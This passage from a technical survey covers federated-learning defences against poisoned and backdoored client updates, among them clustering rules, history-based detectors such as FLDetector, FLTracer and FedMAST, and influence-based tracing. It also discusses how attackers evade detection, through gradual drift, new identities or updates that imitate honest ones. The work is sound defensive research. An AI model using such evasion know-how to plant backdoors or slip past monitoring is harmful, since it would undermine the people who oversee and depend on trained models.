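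DeepSight (2022) decides whether to reject a cluster by examining its members. In the setup *Venomancer* describes, the server feeds 20,000 random inputs through a client's model and records the output layer's response. DeepSight uses these responses and the changes to the output layer to estimate how varied the client's training data were, on the theory that a client training a backdoor concentrates on few labels. It then clusters the clients and rejects any cluster in which a third or more of the members look suspicious. A small cluster can survive if its members seem to have trained on varied data, but an honest clinic that treats only one disease could look suspicious because it also trains on few labels.

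### The same six clients under each rule

Suppose six clients train a model with two parameters and send updates of equal length, so the updates differ only in direction. Three ordinary honest clients send updates pointing at 0, 20 and 40 degrees. Two attackers send updates at 100 and 102 degrees, and an honest hospital with unusual patients sends one at 160 degrees.

In the table, DBSCAN uses a radius of 25 degrees and a minimum of three clients, and the server trusts the largest cluster. FLAME's column covers only its clustering step. The FoolsGold weights are the values before the final step, calculated from this one round with both parameters treated as equally important.

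| Client | Direction | DBSCAN | FLAME | Highest cosine similarity | FoolsGold weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0° | keeps | keeps | 0.940 | 0.08 |
| Honest | 20° | keeps | keeps | 0.940 | 0.08 |
| Honest | 40° | keeps | keeps | 0.940 | 0.08 |
| Attacker | 100° | flags | keeps | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Attacker | 102° | flags | keeps | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Honest, unusual data | 160° | flags | keeps | 0.530 | 1.00 |

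DBSCAN finds both attackers but also flags the unusual hospital, which is even further from the main group than they are. K-means with two clusters would put the hospital in the same group as the attackers. Each group would then have three members, so the server could not identify the attackers by picking the smaller group.

FLAME flags none of the six clients. With six clients, it requires a cluster of at least four, and the only group that large in HDBSCAN's tree contains all six. Four of the clients are honest, but one of them, the unusual hospital, is too far from the other three for the four to form their own cluster. If another honest client joined at 10 degrees, the four ordinary clients would be a majority of the seven, and FLAME would exclude the attackers and the unusual hospital, as DBSCAN does.

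FoolsGold gives the attackers by far the lowest weights and the unusual hospital the highest, so it protects the client that the majority rule excludes. However, its final step would also reduce the three ordinary clients' weights to zero, leaving the hospital as the only contributor. The example makes this outcome more likely because updates with only two parameters can differ in few ways. Honest updates to a real model can differ in many more, but they may not if the clients have similar data.

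Suppose two branches of one hospital have nearly identical patients and send updates at 20 and 21 degrees. Their cosine similarity is 0.9998, higher than the attackers' 0.9994, so FoolsGold would give them about a quarter of the attackers' weight. DBSCAN would keep both because they lie in the middle of the main group. Both rules would penalise two specialist hospitals at 160 and 161 degrees, DBSCAN because they are far from the majority and FoolsGold because they are almost identical to each other.

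Tabassum and Wu (2026) tested FoolsGold in *STAR-FL* with 20 clients, 30% of them malicious. The attack success rate was 39.5% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 100% for plain averaging, and 71.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.5%. Both tests used IID data, so honest clients were likely to resemble each other, whereas FoolsGold assumes they don't. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 labels, the clients had non-IID data, but FoolsGold still only reduced the rate from 52% to 43%.

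### Choosing the trusted group in recent designs

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 give the server an additional reference for deciding which group is honest. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the server already knows a few honest clients. *GSHIELD* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that nobody attacks in the opening rounds. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares each group with a record of the latest update from every client seen so far. STAR-FL has no such reference and applies the similarity rule to clusters.

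| Design | Features | Grouping method | How the server labels groups | Clients | Malicious share tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCAgg | two principal components | DBSCAN | trusts the group containing or nearest to known honest clients | 20 or 50 | 10% and 60%, and 5–80% in one series |
| GShield | final layer | k-means, later a cut-off | trusts the largest, densest group of the opening rounds | 50 | 5–25% |
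| STAR-FL | final layer, two principal components | k-means | distrusts the group whose members are most alike | 20 | 10–30% |
| FedLNS | normalisation layers | one or two bell-shaped groups | trusts the group nearer the recorded median | 200 | 0–40% |

#### Known honest clients

EnCAgg uses the known honest clients both to set DBSCAN's radius and to choose which cluster to trust. The server sorts the distances between all pairs of these clients and takes the value a fifth of the way up the list as the radius. The two clients that distance apart become the reference pair. If they fall into a cluster, the server trusts that cluster. If DBSCAN marks them as noise but finds several clusters, the server trusts the one whose centre is closest to them. To stop attackers from joining a cluster through a chain of closely spaced updates, the server also rejects any cluster member more than three radii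 from every known honest client.

DBSCAN may label honest clients with unusual data as noise, so EnCAgg tries to include them in the trusted cluster. A small neural network generates artificial points around the cluster's edge, and the server runs DBSCAN again with these points included. The points can connect the cluster to an honest client just outside it. The server discards the artificial points before averaging. In a test on news recommendation, performance fell by only about 0.1 points without this network, and by about 0.7 without the reduction to two dimensions.

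The reference clients allow EnCAgg to work even when most clients are malicious. One test on CIFAR-10 used "a little is enough" (ALIE), an attack that computes a harmful update close enough to honest ones to avoid detection. With 60% of 20 clients malicious, EnCAgg reached 80.69% accuracy, close to its 81.57% without an attack. The best of the seven other methods reached 20.19%. DPFLA, which runs k-means and treats the larger cluster as honest, reached 17.07% in that test and only 39.53% when 10% of the clients were malicious. Plain averaging reached 37.07% at 10%, so k-means hardly helped even with a large honest majority.

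Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tested an attack designed for EnCAgg, in which malicious clients imitate honest ones in the two visible dimensions and hide the harmful change in the others. With 60% of clients malicious, EnCAgg reached 94.67% accuracy, compared with 73.11% for plain averaging.

The main difficulty is finding the reference clients. The method requires at least two and allows up to half of the honest clients, so with 12 attackers among 20 clients, the server may know as many as four of the eight honest ones in advance. A hospital network might be able to audit a few members, but a phone network would struggle to do so without running its own devices. The choice of reference clients also determines which updates count as normal. If they are all general hospitals, an honest specialist clinic's update may be too far from theirs to be included in the average.

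#### Opening rounds without attacks

GShield needs no known clients, but it does need a period that the operator can assume to be free of attacks. For the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds, the server computes the cosine similarities between the clients' final-layer updates, splits the clients in two with k-means and trusts the largest, densest cluster. It records the average similarity $\mu$ within that cluster and its standard deviation $\sigma$. In later rounds, it computes a similarity score for each client and measures how far the score lies from that average:

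$$d_i = \frac{|\text{sim}_i - \mu|}{\sigma}$$

The server excludes clients for which $d_i$ exceeds a set cut-off. It no longer has to decide in each round which cluster is malicious, but an attacker who takes part from the beginning can influence the baseline. Even if every client in the opening rounds is honest, as the method assumes, k-means still produces two clusters, and the server leaves the honest updates in one of them out of the model.

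Sameera and colleagues tested GShield on non-IID data against label flipping, in which malicious clients relabel their examples of one class as another. They measured the share of examples from the attacked class that the final model classified correctly. With 25% of clients malicious and five attack-free opening rounds, the share was 92.3% on Fashion-MNIST with GShield and 85.0% with FLAME. On CIC-Darknet2020, a collection of network-traffic records, it was 76.8% with GShield and 0.2% with FLAME. The attackers joined only after the opening rounds in all of these tests, so the results do not cover attackers present from the start.

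#### A record of other clients

FedLNS is a defence for language models, where comparing whole updates takes a lot of computation. It uses only the changes to the normalisation layers, small sets of parameters that rescale the signals passing through the model. The server keeps the latest such change from every client that has participated. It takes the median change for each parameter and measures how far each client in the current round deviates from these medians, relative to the usual spread.

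The server then fits two statistical models to the round's clients, one with a single bell-shaped group and one with two. It chooses between them using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalises extra parameters. If the criterion favours one group, the server keeps every client; otherwise, it keeps only the group with the smaller typical deviation from the recorded median. Allowing a single group is meant to avoid splitting the clients when all of them are honest, as k-means does. However, Li and colleagues found that always using two groups gave nearly identical results.

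The FedLNS experiments had 200 clients, and the server picked 20 at random in each round. When 40% of all clients are malicious, attackers are a majority of the 20 by chance in roughly a tenth of rounds. A rule that trusts the round's largest group could then choose the attackers. FedLNS makes this less likely by starting to update the model only once its record covers 100 clients, and by comparing each group with the whole record.

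The malicious clients trained on text in which each target word or word fragment was replaced with a random one. Li and colleagues measured perplexity, a model's uncertainty about the correct text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to choosing among 100 equally likely options. For a GPT-style model on IID data with 40% of clients malicious, FedLNS reached 1,282 and the best competing method 1,450. As the malicious share rose from 0% to 40%, perplexity increased by 2.8% with FedLNS, 15.2% with FLAME and 28.0% with plain averaging. On non-IID data with the same 40% malicious share, FedLNS reached 1,287 and its best competitor 1,580.

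These are very weak language models, trained from scratch, and random replacement is a crude attack. The threat model excludes Sybil clients and attackers who imitate honest normalisation changes, so the experiments do not show how FedLNS would perform against a careful backdoor.

#### Similarity within clusters

STAR-FL reduces each client's final-layer update to two principal components and splits the clients with k-means. It then computes the average cosine similarity within each cluster and treats the cluster with the higher average as malicious. A second test compares each client with its own past. According to the paper's text, the server removes only clients that both tests flag, but in the pseudocode it removes any client that either test flags, which would exclude many more honest ones.

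Attackers' updates can resemble each other only if at least two attackers take part in the same round. In the experiments, the server selected half of the 20 clients each round. With 10% malicious, there were two attackers, and the server selected both in only 24% of rounds on average. In the other 76%, k-means would still produce two clusters and the similarity rule would still label one of them malicious, even though at most one attacker was present.

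Even so, with 30% of clients malicious, STAR-FL kept the attack success rate to 3.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 4.1% on CIFAR-10, far below FoolsGold's rates in the same comparison. But STAR-FL also uses a form of robust aggregation, which reverses the change to any parameter when too few clients agree on its direction. With 10% of clients malicious, the attack success rates on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 were 1.3% and 4.7% with robust aggregation alone, 2.0% and 4.6% with clustering alone, and 2.3% and 3.2% with the full system. Each component alone did about as well as the full system, so the experiment does not separate their contributions.

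Non-IID data made the defence less effective. In the most uneven setting Tabassum and Wu tried, with 30% of clients malicious, the attack success rate rose to 20.1% on Fashion-MNIST and 13.0% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 43%, from about 73% with IID data.

The results reported for all four designs mainly measure how well the final model performed, rather than the false positive and false negative rates that attribution depends on. A model can perform well even though the server excluded many honest clients, if the remaining honest clients had similar data to those excluded. It can also perform well if the server missed attackers whose updates had little effect.

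### How FLAME did in an outside test

Jia and colleagues tested FLAME against three attacks while developing FLForensics. They had an interest in showing that such defences fail, but they used FLAME's recommended settings. As in their main experiment, 20% of clients were malicious and all clients took part in every round. Each cell shows the attack success rate with plain averaging, followed by the rate with FLAME.

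| Dataset | Scaling attack | ALIE attack | Edge attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 68.2% → 64.4% | 95.6% → 95.8% | 17.4% → 8.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95.3% → 2.4% | 94.1% → 2.0% | 99.0% → 99.0% |
| MNIST | 95.0% → 0.5% | 94.4% → 0.5% | 99.0% → 7.0% |
| ImageNet-Fruits | 88.1% → 10.2% | 100% → 95.2% | 28.3% → 46.5% |
| Sentiment140 | 99.5% → 23.2% | 100% → 12.2% | 60.0% → 17.5% |

On CIFAR-10, FLAME had almost no effect on the scaling and ALIE attacks. Both are backdoor attacks here, and neither was easy for the server to detect. Jia and colleagues set the scaling attack's factor to 1, so the attackers sent updates of ordinary size, trained on poisoned data. The edge attack uses mislabelled examples from an unusual source, such as the unripe bananas.

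Non-IID data, which Jia and colleagues blame for the failures, cannot be the whole explanation. They divided all four image datasets the same way, sending half of each label's examples to one group of clients and spreading the rest over the others, and FLAME still stopped the scaling and ALIE attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The CIFAR-10 images are harder to classify, and the network trained on them was larger. Either difference may also have contributed, but the experiment did not vary them separately.

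FLAME also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.7% to 77.4% when nobody was attacking. Shortening updates and adding random values probably caused some of the loss, and excluding honest clients may have added to it. With 100 clients, a majority cluster needs only 51 members, so FLAME could identify all 20 attackers and still exclude 29 of the 80 honest clients, a false positive rate of 36%.

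## Comparing each client with its own past

In the six-client example, the majority rule excluded an honest hospital with unusual patients along with the attackers. The server might avoid that mistake by comparing the hospital's updates with its own earlier ones. If a hospital specialises in a rare disease, its updates differ from the others in much the same way every round. If an attacker trains normally for 200 rounds and then starts to insert a backdoor, the comparison may reveal the change even if the new updates look ordinary beside other clients' updates.

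The comparison needs client identifiers that stay the same across rounds and a stored history for each client. A departure from that history is evidence only that an update was unusual. An honest hospital's updates may also change suddenly, for instance when it buys a new scanner.

### Predicting the next update

*FLDetector* (2022) introduced a detector that predicts what each client will send next and measures how wrong the prediction was. It works with gradients. A client's gradient is the direction in which its error rises fastest, so a client that takes one training step sends an update pointing the opposite way. When the global model moves, an honest client's gradient changes by an amount that depends on the curvature of its loss, meaning how quickly the slope changes from place to place. FLDetector predicts

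$$\hat g_t^{(i)} = g_{t-1}^{(i)} + \hat H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $g_{t-1}^{(i)}$ is the gradient from client $i$ in the previous round, $w_t - w_{t-1}$ is the change in the global model, and $\hat H_t$ is the estimated curvature. The exact curvature matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, or 73 billion entries for ResNet-20. The server therefore uses L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates the matrix's effect from recent changes in the global model and in the average gradient. It uses the same estimate for every client.

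Suppose the model has a single parameter, which moves from 1.0 to 1.5, and the estimated curvature is 2. The formula then predicts that every client's gradient will rise by 1.

| Client | Last gradient | Predicted | Sent | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, ordinary data | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, unusual data | −8 | −7 | −7 | 0 |
| Honest, unusual data with curvature 4 | −8 | −7 | −6 | 1 |
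| Attacker that reverses its gradient's sign | +2 | +3 | +1 | 2 |
| Attacker that trains as instructed on poisoned data | −6 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

The first hospital with unusual data is far from the ordinary client, but its prediction error is zero. The attacker that reverses signs sends a gradient that falls when the formula predicts a rise. The other two rows show weaknesses in the method. An honest client has a prediction error if its curvature differs from the shared estimate, while an attacker that trains normally on poisoned data has none.

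FLDetector turns the errors into labels in four steps:

1. It measures the distance between the predicted and the actual gradient, $d_t^{(i)} = \lVert \hat g_t^{(i)} - g_t^{(i)} \rVert_2$.
2. It divides each client's distance by the sum over all clients, so that rounds with large errors do not dominate.
3. It averages the result over the last $N$ rounds to get a suspicion score:

$$s_t^{(i)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=0}^{N-1} \frac{d_{t-r}^{(i)}}{\sum_j d_{t-r}^{(j)}}$$

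4. It checks whether the scores form more than one group. If they do, it splits the clients in two with k-means and labels the group with the higher average score malicious.

In the original experiments, $N$ was 10, detection began at round 50, and every client took part in every round. *FLDetector* reported accurate detection of several attacks. It also proved that attackers have higher expected scores, but only for IID data and attackers that reverse their updates. The proof therefore doesn't cover honest clients with unusual data, who benefit most from being compared with their own past.

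### Two re-tests of FLDetector

Jia and colleagues re-tested FLDetector on non-IID data with 20% of clients malicious. Neil Gong co-wrote both their paper and the original FLDetector paper, so the test is less likely to be unfair to FLDetector than most comparisons with a rival method. The table gives the detection accuracy.

| Dataset | Scaling attack | ALIE attack | Edge attack |
|---|---|---|---|
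| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 0% | 16% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 0% | 39% |
| MNIST | 96% | 0% | 16% |
| Sentiment140 | 2% | 1% | 8% |
| ImageNet-Fruits | 47.5% | 7.5% | 75% |

A method that flagged nobody would have scored 80%, and FLDetector beat that in only 2 of the 15 tests. Against the scaling attack on CIFAR-10, FLDetector missed 85% of the attackers and flagged 54% of the honest clients.

The zeros are more informative than a score near 50%, which random labelling would give. To get every client wrong, FLDetector must have separated the 20 attackers from the 80 honest clients perfectly and then swapped the labels. Under ALIE, the attackers had the lower prediction errors, probably because they build their updates from an average over several clients, which varies less from round to round than one client's training does. Size may also have played a part. The original paper tested a variant that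 scored clients only by the size of their updates, and under ALIE it also got every label wrong.

Reversing the rule would not solve the problem, because detection accuracy on MNIST under the scaling attack would drop from 96% to 4%. The server does not know which attack it faces, and an attacker who knows the rule can choose an attack that puts the malicious clients in the trusted group. When FLDetector flagged 80 of 100 clients, its labels were reversed, and a server that acted on them would exclude every honest client and train only on the attackers' updates. The server could have noticed that something was wrong, because the usual threat model assumes that most clients are honest.

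The attackers in Jia and colleagues' scaling tests poisoned their data and then trained as instructed, and FLDetector still found 19 of the 20 on MNIST. This complicates Jia and colleagues' argument that FLDetector fundamentally cannot detect such clients. The attackers had added marked copies of images to their data. A pass over the larger dataset takes more training steps and probably produces longer updates, which may be why FLDetector detected them.

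A second re-test, in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), included runs without attackers. In those runs, FLDetector labelled only 52% to 68% of clients correctly across five datasets and wrongly flagged the rest as malicious. Its check for more than one group should have prevented this. Its accuracy was higher, between 79% and 99%, when 30% of clients were malicious and used the Trim attack, in which they craft their updates directly instead of training normally.

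### FLTracer: four features and a task comparison

In FLTracer, Zhang and colleagues first split each update into four features so that small anomalies stay visible. They then compare clients within the round, and only after that use a client's history to look for a sudden change in its behaviour.

| Feature | Contents | Attacks it should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sign vector | whether each parameter rose or fell | reversed updates |
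| Sort vector | the client's rank among the round's clients on each parameter | added noise, enlarged or specially crafted updates |
| Classifier vector | the weights and biases of the final layer | training on wrong labels |
| Feature-extractor vector | an anomaly score for each filter in the earlier layers | backdoors |

For each of the first three features, the server uses principal component analysis to reduce every client to one number. It then measures that number's distance from the round's median, in units comparable to a standard deviation, and flags the client if the distance exceeds 2.5. In a bell curve, 99.38% of values lie below 2.5 standard deviations, so an ordinary client would rarely score so high. Zhang and colleagues give this figure as the probability that a flagged client is malicious, but that probability also depends on how many attackers there are.

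The feature-extractor vector goes through a task comparison. The server takes the median of the clients' filter scores as the normal pattern and computes, for each layer, how strongly a client's scores correlate with it:

$$\text{TSim} = \frac{(A_p - \bar A_p)\cdot(A_i - \bar A_i)}{\lVert A_p - \bar A_p\rVert\,\lVert A_i - \bar A_i\rVert}$$

Here $A_i$ holds client $i$'s filter scores in the layer, $A_p$ holds the median scores, and the bars denote averages. A client training a backdoor learns two tasks at once, which tends to lower the similarity in the deeper layers. If the similarity in any layer is close to −1, the server flags the client immediately. If the similarity is negative in every layer, or falls from the first layer to the last, the client becomes a candidate. Honest clients with very unusual data can show the same signs, so the server compares each candidate with its own history.

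### Tracking a client with a Kalman filter

For each layer, the server computes a domain distance, which is the average difference between a client's current filter scores and its own scores from earlier rounds. To tell a real change from ordinary fluctuation, FLTracer uses a method based on the Kalman filter, which tracks a quantity that can only be measured with some error. The Kalman filter keeps an estimate of the quantity and a variance that expresses how uncertain the estimate is.

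Suppose the estimate of one client's domain distance is 0.50, with a variance of 0.03. The true value may drift between rounds, which adds 0.01 to the variance, and each measurement has an error variance of 0.04.

1. The filter predicts 0.50 for the next round, with a variance of 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04.
2. The server measures 0.60. The prediction and the measurement are equally uncertain, so the filter moves its estimate halfway, to 0.55. The fraction of the gap that it covers, here 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.5, is called the gain. The variance falls to 0.02.
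3. For the following round, the filter predicts 0.55, with a variance of 0.03. A measurement would typically differ from this by √(0.03 + 0.04) ≈ 0.26.
4. The client begins training on marked images, and the server measures 2.00. The gap of 1.45 is about 5.5 times the typical difference, so the server flags the client.

If the client's distance instead rose gradually, by 0.1 in every round, the gap would settle at about 0.26, the typical difference, and the server would have little reason to flag it. After 15 rounds, the client would have moved about as far as the attacker in step 4. This tolerance lets honest clients collect new data without being flagged, but a patient attacker could exploit it too. Zhang and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, but not a gradual one.

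FLTracer mainly uses the prediction half of the filter. It fits a prediction formula for each client from three rounds of data. The formula uses the client's last state, the global model and a term for the client's dataset, and FLTracer compares each prediction with the next measurement. The published formulas do not include a gain. Instead, the server follows slow changes by updating the dataset term each round for clients it considers honest.

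### What FLTracer's averages cover

Zhang and colleagues report an average true positive rate of 96.88% and an average false positive rate of 2.67% across 57 combinations of attack, dataset and model, all with non-IID data.

| Tests | Combinations | Data | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attacks | 33 | handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 | 95.24% | 2.95% |
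| Backdoor attacks | 24 | CIFAR-10, traffic signs, phone motion sensors, driving scenes | 99.13% | 2.29% |
| All | 57 | | 96.88% | 2.67% |

The best competing method, DnC, averaged 74.19% and 22.72% on the untargeted attacks. But these attacks began in the first round, so the attackers had no earlier normal behaviour to depart from, and FLTracer's success there must come mostly from comparing clients with one another. The backdoor attacks began only after the model had converged, usually at round 200. They were the easiest case for a method that detects change, because they started abruptly after a long normal period.

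FLTracer's history check reduced false accusations under one attack and slightly increased them under another. Against the Blind attack, which changes the training code to balance the backdoor with ordinary accuracy, the false positive rate was 14.7% without the check and 6.8% with it. Against BadNets, which trains on marked images, the rate was 0.8% without the check and 2.3% with it. FLTracer found at least 99% of the malicious clients in all four cases.

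Zhang and colleagues accept that keeping poisoned updates out will exclude some honest clients whose data change abruptly. A flag excludes a client for only one round, but the server updates the dataset term only for clients it considers honest. The server could therefore keep comparing updates from the hospital with the new scanner against a term that reflects the old one. If the server also updated the term for flagged clients, an attacker could establish its new behaviour as normal.

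One FLTracer experiment did include changing data. The clients trained on daytime driving scenes, then added dusk scenes from round 200 and night scenes from round 300, while the attackers began a backdoor attack at round 200. FLTracer blocked the backdoor with little effect on the model's performance. But every client's data changed at the same time, so the experiment does not show how FLTracer treats an honest client whose data changes alone.

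FLTracer makes a decision in every round, so it also builds up a provenance record. The record contains the round in which a client first looked anomalous, the feature that revealed it, and the affected part of the model. FLTracer uses this record to infer the type of attack, and its success rate in doing so ranged from 78% for specially crafted untargeted updates to 95% for training on wrong labels. It records the inferred goal as the attack's "objective", but this label describes a pattern in the parameters that accidentally mislabelled data could also produce.

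### FedMAST: several kinds of evidence and a quarantined history

Subramanian and colleagues designed FedMAST for attackers who know which signals a server checks and suppress them. It scores each client on seven kinds of evidence, of which four can lead directly to rejection:

- how far the client's features lie from the round's median;
- how far pairs of related features deviate together, which can expose an attacker who keeps the whole update short but concentrates the change in the late layers;
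- how far the features lie from a history of accepted updates;
- whether the structure of the client's updates keeps drifting in the same direction.

The server normally rejects a client that fails two of the first three tests, while drift can be enough by itself. To measure drift, the server computes a score $s_a$ at the client's $a$-th appearance. The score depends on how far the changes in the middle and late layers are concentrated in a single dominant direction, and it can be positive or negative. The server then keeps a running average:

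$$D_a = 0.7\,D_{a-1} + 0.3\,s_a$$

Random fluctuations in a client's updates tend to cancel out, but small pushes in the same direction add up each time the client takes part. This accumulated drift was decisive in detecting layer-wise gradient alignment, an attack that keeps each layer's change close to the honest direction. FedMAST caught 99.7% of the malicious updates in that test, but only 29.6% without the drift score and 67.5% without its stored history.

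The drift threshold is the 85th percentile of the clients' scores or 0.5, whichever is higher. When the percentile is higher, about 15% of the clients with enough history exceed the threshold, even if none is an attacker.

An attacker could also corrupt the history by gradually shifting what the server considers normal. FedMAST therefore quarantines suspicious rounds, combining the accepted updates with a median instead of an average and adding nothing to the history. In other rounds, it adds only accepted clients whose anomaly scores are no higher than the round's median. This keeps many attacks out of the history, but it also excludes honest clients that are unusual in every round.

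Much of the history FedMAST uses describes the group rather than the individual client, because its baseline pools accepted updates from different clients. An honest client with permanently unusual data can therefore fail the same tests repeatedly. Across the six main attacks, FedMAST rejected 13.5% of honest updates, but for five sets of client data the figure was 69.2%. Those five supplied 6.5% of the honest updates and a third of the false rejections. In one test with more uneven data, the five worst-affected clients had roughly the same mix of labels as the others, so an unusual mix does not explain their rejections. Subramanian and colleagues suggest calibrating the thresholds for each client.

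FedMAST protected the model well despite these errors. The attack success rate averaged 1.51% across the six attacks, and accuracy on ordinary inputs averaged 94.84%. In these tests, however, the server began with a history of 50 attack-free rounds.

### Tracking the losses that clients report

The method in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* needs much less history. Each client reports its average training loss $\ell$, and the server computes the relative change since the previous round:

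$$\Delta_t^{(i)} = \frac{\lvert \ell_t^{(i)} - \ell_{t-1}^{(i)} \rvert}{\ell_{t-1}^{(i)}}$$

A fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.8 is a relative change of 0.1, while a jump from 0.5 to 1.5 is a relative change of 2. The server flags a client if this change exceeds an upper threshold. It also flags a client whose loss stays high and hardly changes, since the client may be a free-rider. A flagged client keeps taking part, but with a reduced weight for a fixed number of rounds, and then regains its full weight unless the server flags it again. The period of reduced weight limits attackers that alternate between normal and malicious behaviour.

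The only experiment had five clients, one of them malicious, training on MNIST for 20 rounds. Final accuracy was 84% with the defence and 41% with plain averaging. The paper describes the malicious client as manipulating its reported loss, but plain averaging does not use reported losses, so false reports alone could not have reduced accuracy to 41%. The client must have harmed the model in another way, which the paper does not explain. The experiment also favours the defence, because the attacker reported erratic losses instead of plausible ones.

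### Attackers with no useful past

A client that attacks from its first round has no normal behaviour to compare with. When Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of attack against FLTracer, they treated every candidate flagged by the task comparison as malicious, which removed the check that protects honest clients with unusual data. The attack success rate was 14.0% and ordinary accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points. They do not give a false positive rate for this test. They argue that early backdoors are hard to insert because the model is still inaccurate and honest updates follow more general patterns.

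FedMAST also coped with an attack that began in the first round, when it had no stored history. It accepted the malicious updates in its two warm-up rounds, when the attack success rate reached about 20%, and rejected all 98 that followed. The test used only one type of attack, which enlarges the malicious update. FedMAST probably relied heavily on comparisons within the round, since its history was only a few rounds long when the rejections began.

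Clients that the server rarely selects take a long time to build up a history. FLTracer needs three rounds of data from each client, and FedMAST needs five appearances before it can flag drift. If the server selects 10% of clients per round, a client takes 30 rounds on average to reach FLTracer's minimum and 50 to reach FedMAST's. At 1%, it takes 300 and 500, and a phone that joins only once never reaches either. Long gaps also make FLDetector's predictions less reliable, because the global model may have changed a lot since the client's last update.

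An attacker can also discard its history by returning under a new identity. Subramanian and colleagues did not test FedMAST against identity changes or Sybil clients. The server could give newcomers a low weight until they build up a record, but honest newcomers would lose influence too. In a phone network, almost every client may be a newcomer. The attacker could also have its new identities behave normally for a while before attacking.

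A client that poisons its data in the same way from the first round is hard for these methods to detect because its updates can be as consistent as those of an honest specialist hospital. Logging more rounds does not help, since there is no change to find. FLTracer's lowest true positive rates, 67.5% and 75%, came from clients that trained on wrongly labelled CIFAR-10 images from the first round. In the 75% case, the model's accuracy fell by only 2.2 percentage points, so the missed attackers did little damage.

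## Tracing a wrong prediction back to clients through influence scores

Comparing a client with its own past reveals little if the client has poisoned its data since the first round. Tracing can still find that client because the server looks for updates that pushed the model towards a known error, whether or not they looked unusual.

### Tracing poisoned examples in ordinary training

Researchers first worked on this problem for centralised training, where one organisation holds all the data. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts from an input that the model misclassified and searches the training set for the examples responsible.

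They search for groups of examples because a backdoor usually needs many poisoned examples, each of which contributes little. Influence functions, a standard way to estimate how one training example affects one prediction, did poorly in their test on CIFAR-10. Precision, the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, was below 69%, and so was recall, the share of poisoned examples found. On ImageNet, the calculation was still running after 15 days on four graphics processors.

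Poison Forensics repeats two steps:

1. **Clustering.** For each example, it computes how the final layer's parameters would have to change for the model to have no opinion about that example, giving every label the same probability. K-means then splits the examples into two clusters according to these changes.
2. **Pruning.** It fine-tunes a copy of the model to forget one cluster while still performing well on the rest of the data. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model, the cluster is innocent and drops out of the search.

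The process ends when it can no longer split or prune the remaining examples, which it treats as the poison. The pruning step gives a clear signal. In one attack on CIFAR-10, the model gave the wrong label a probability of about 91%, which rose to about 98% after the model unlearned an innocent cluster and fell to about 0.1% after it unlearned a poisoned one.

Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. The poisoned examples the method missed may not have mattered much. In one attack, leaving them out of training lowered the attack success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for an equally large random set of poisoned examples. *Delta-Influence* (2024) later made influence functions work for this task, tracing poisoned examples from as little as one affected input.

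### Why it does not carry over to clients

A federated server cannot carry out either step, because it has no training examples to cluster or fine-tune on. Even if it had the examples, it would miss update poisoning, because a client can train on honest data and then alter the update it sends. Shan and colleagues exclude attacks that change the parameters directly.

The server might instead try to make the model forget one client at a time, but this can fail when attackers cooperate. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) studies a related system where several owners contribute private data to one model. It shows that, in an idealised setting, even perfect forgetting fails if the attacker puts the same poisoned examples into two owners' datasets. Forgetting either owner leaves the other's copy in place, so the model still makes the error and both owners look innocent.

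Jia and colleagues tested how well Poison Forensics would do if the server had the clients' data. They flagged any client with an above-average share of suspected examples. On CIFAR-10, this method found every malicious client but flagged 12.5% to 22.5% of the honest ones, depending on the attack. In its worst test, on ImageNet-Fruits, it missed half of the malicious clients and flagged 37.5% of the honest ones.

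FLForensics needs only the global models and updates that the server saved at checkpoints. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that federated tracing methods typically depend on stored gradient information of this kind and therefore do not extend to code-completion models, whose developers do not keep it.

### Deriving the influence score

Let $x$ be the target input and $y$ the wrong label that the model gives it. FLForensics measures the error with the cross-entropy loss, $\ell(x,y;w)$, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that model $w$ gives to $y$ for the input $x$. A low loss therefore means that the model is confident in the wrong label. Poisoning makes this loss fall during training, and the server's task is to identify the clients that made it fall.

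The total fall over $R$ rounds is the sum of the falls in each round:

$$\ell(x,y;w_0) - \ell(x,y;w_R) = \sum_{t=0}^{R-1} \big[\ell(x,y;w_t) - \ell(x,y;w_{t+1})\big]$$

If a round changes the model only slightly, a first-order expansion gives a good estimate of the new loss:

$$\ell(x,y;w_{t+1}) \approx \ell(x,y;w_t) + \nabla \ell(x,y;w_t)^\top (w_{t+1} - w_t)$$

Here $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of the loss. Substituting the estimate into the sum gives

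$$\ell(x,y;w_0) - \ell(x,y;w_R) \approx -\sum_{t=0}^{R-1} \nabla \ell(x,y;w_t)^\top (w_{t+1} - w_t)$$

The step $w_{t+1} - w_t$ combines the updates of all the clients in the round. To score client $i$, FLForensics replaces it with the step the model would have taken if the server had applied only that client's update, which is $\alpha_t\, g_t^{(i)}$ for a learning rate $\alpha_t$. It then adds up the results over the checkpoints, $\Omega$, in which the client took part:

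$$s_i = -\sum_{t \in \Omega,\; i \in C_t} \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x,y;w_t)^\top g_t^{(i)}$$

A positive score means that, on balance, the client's updates pushed the model towards the wrong label. According to Rose and colleagues, TracInCP, an earlier method for explaining predictions, scores individual training examples with a similar sum.

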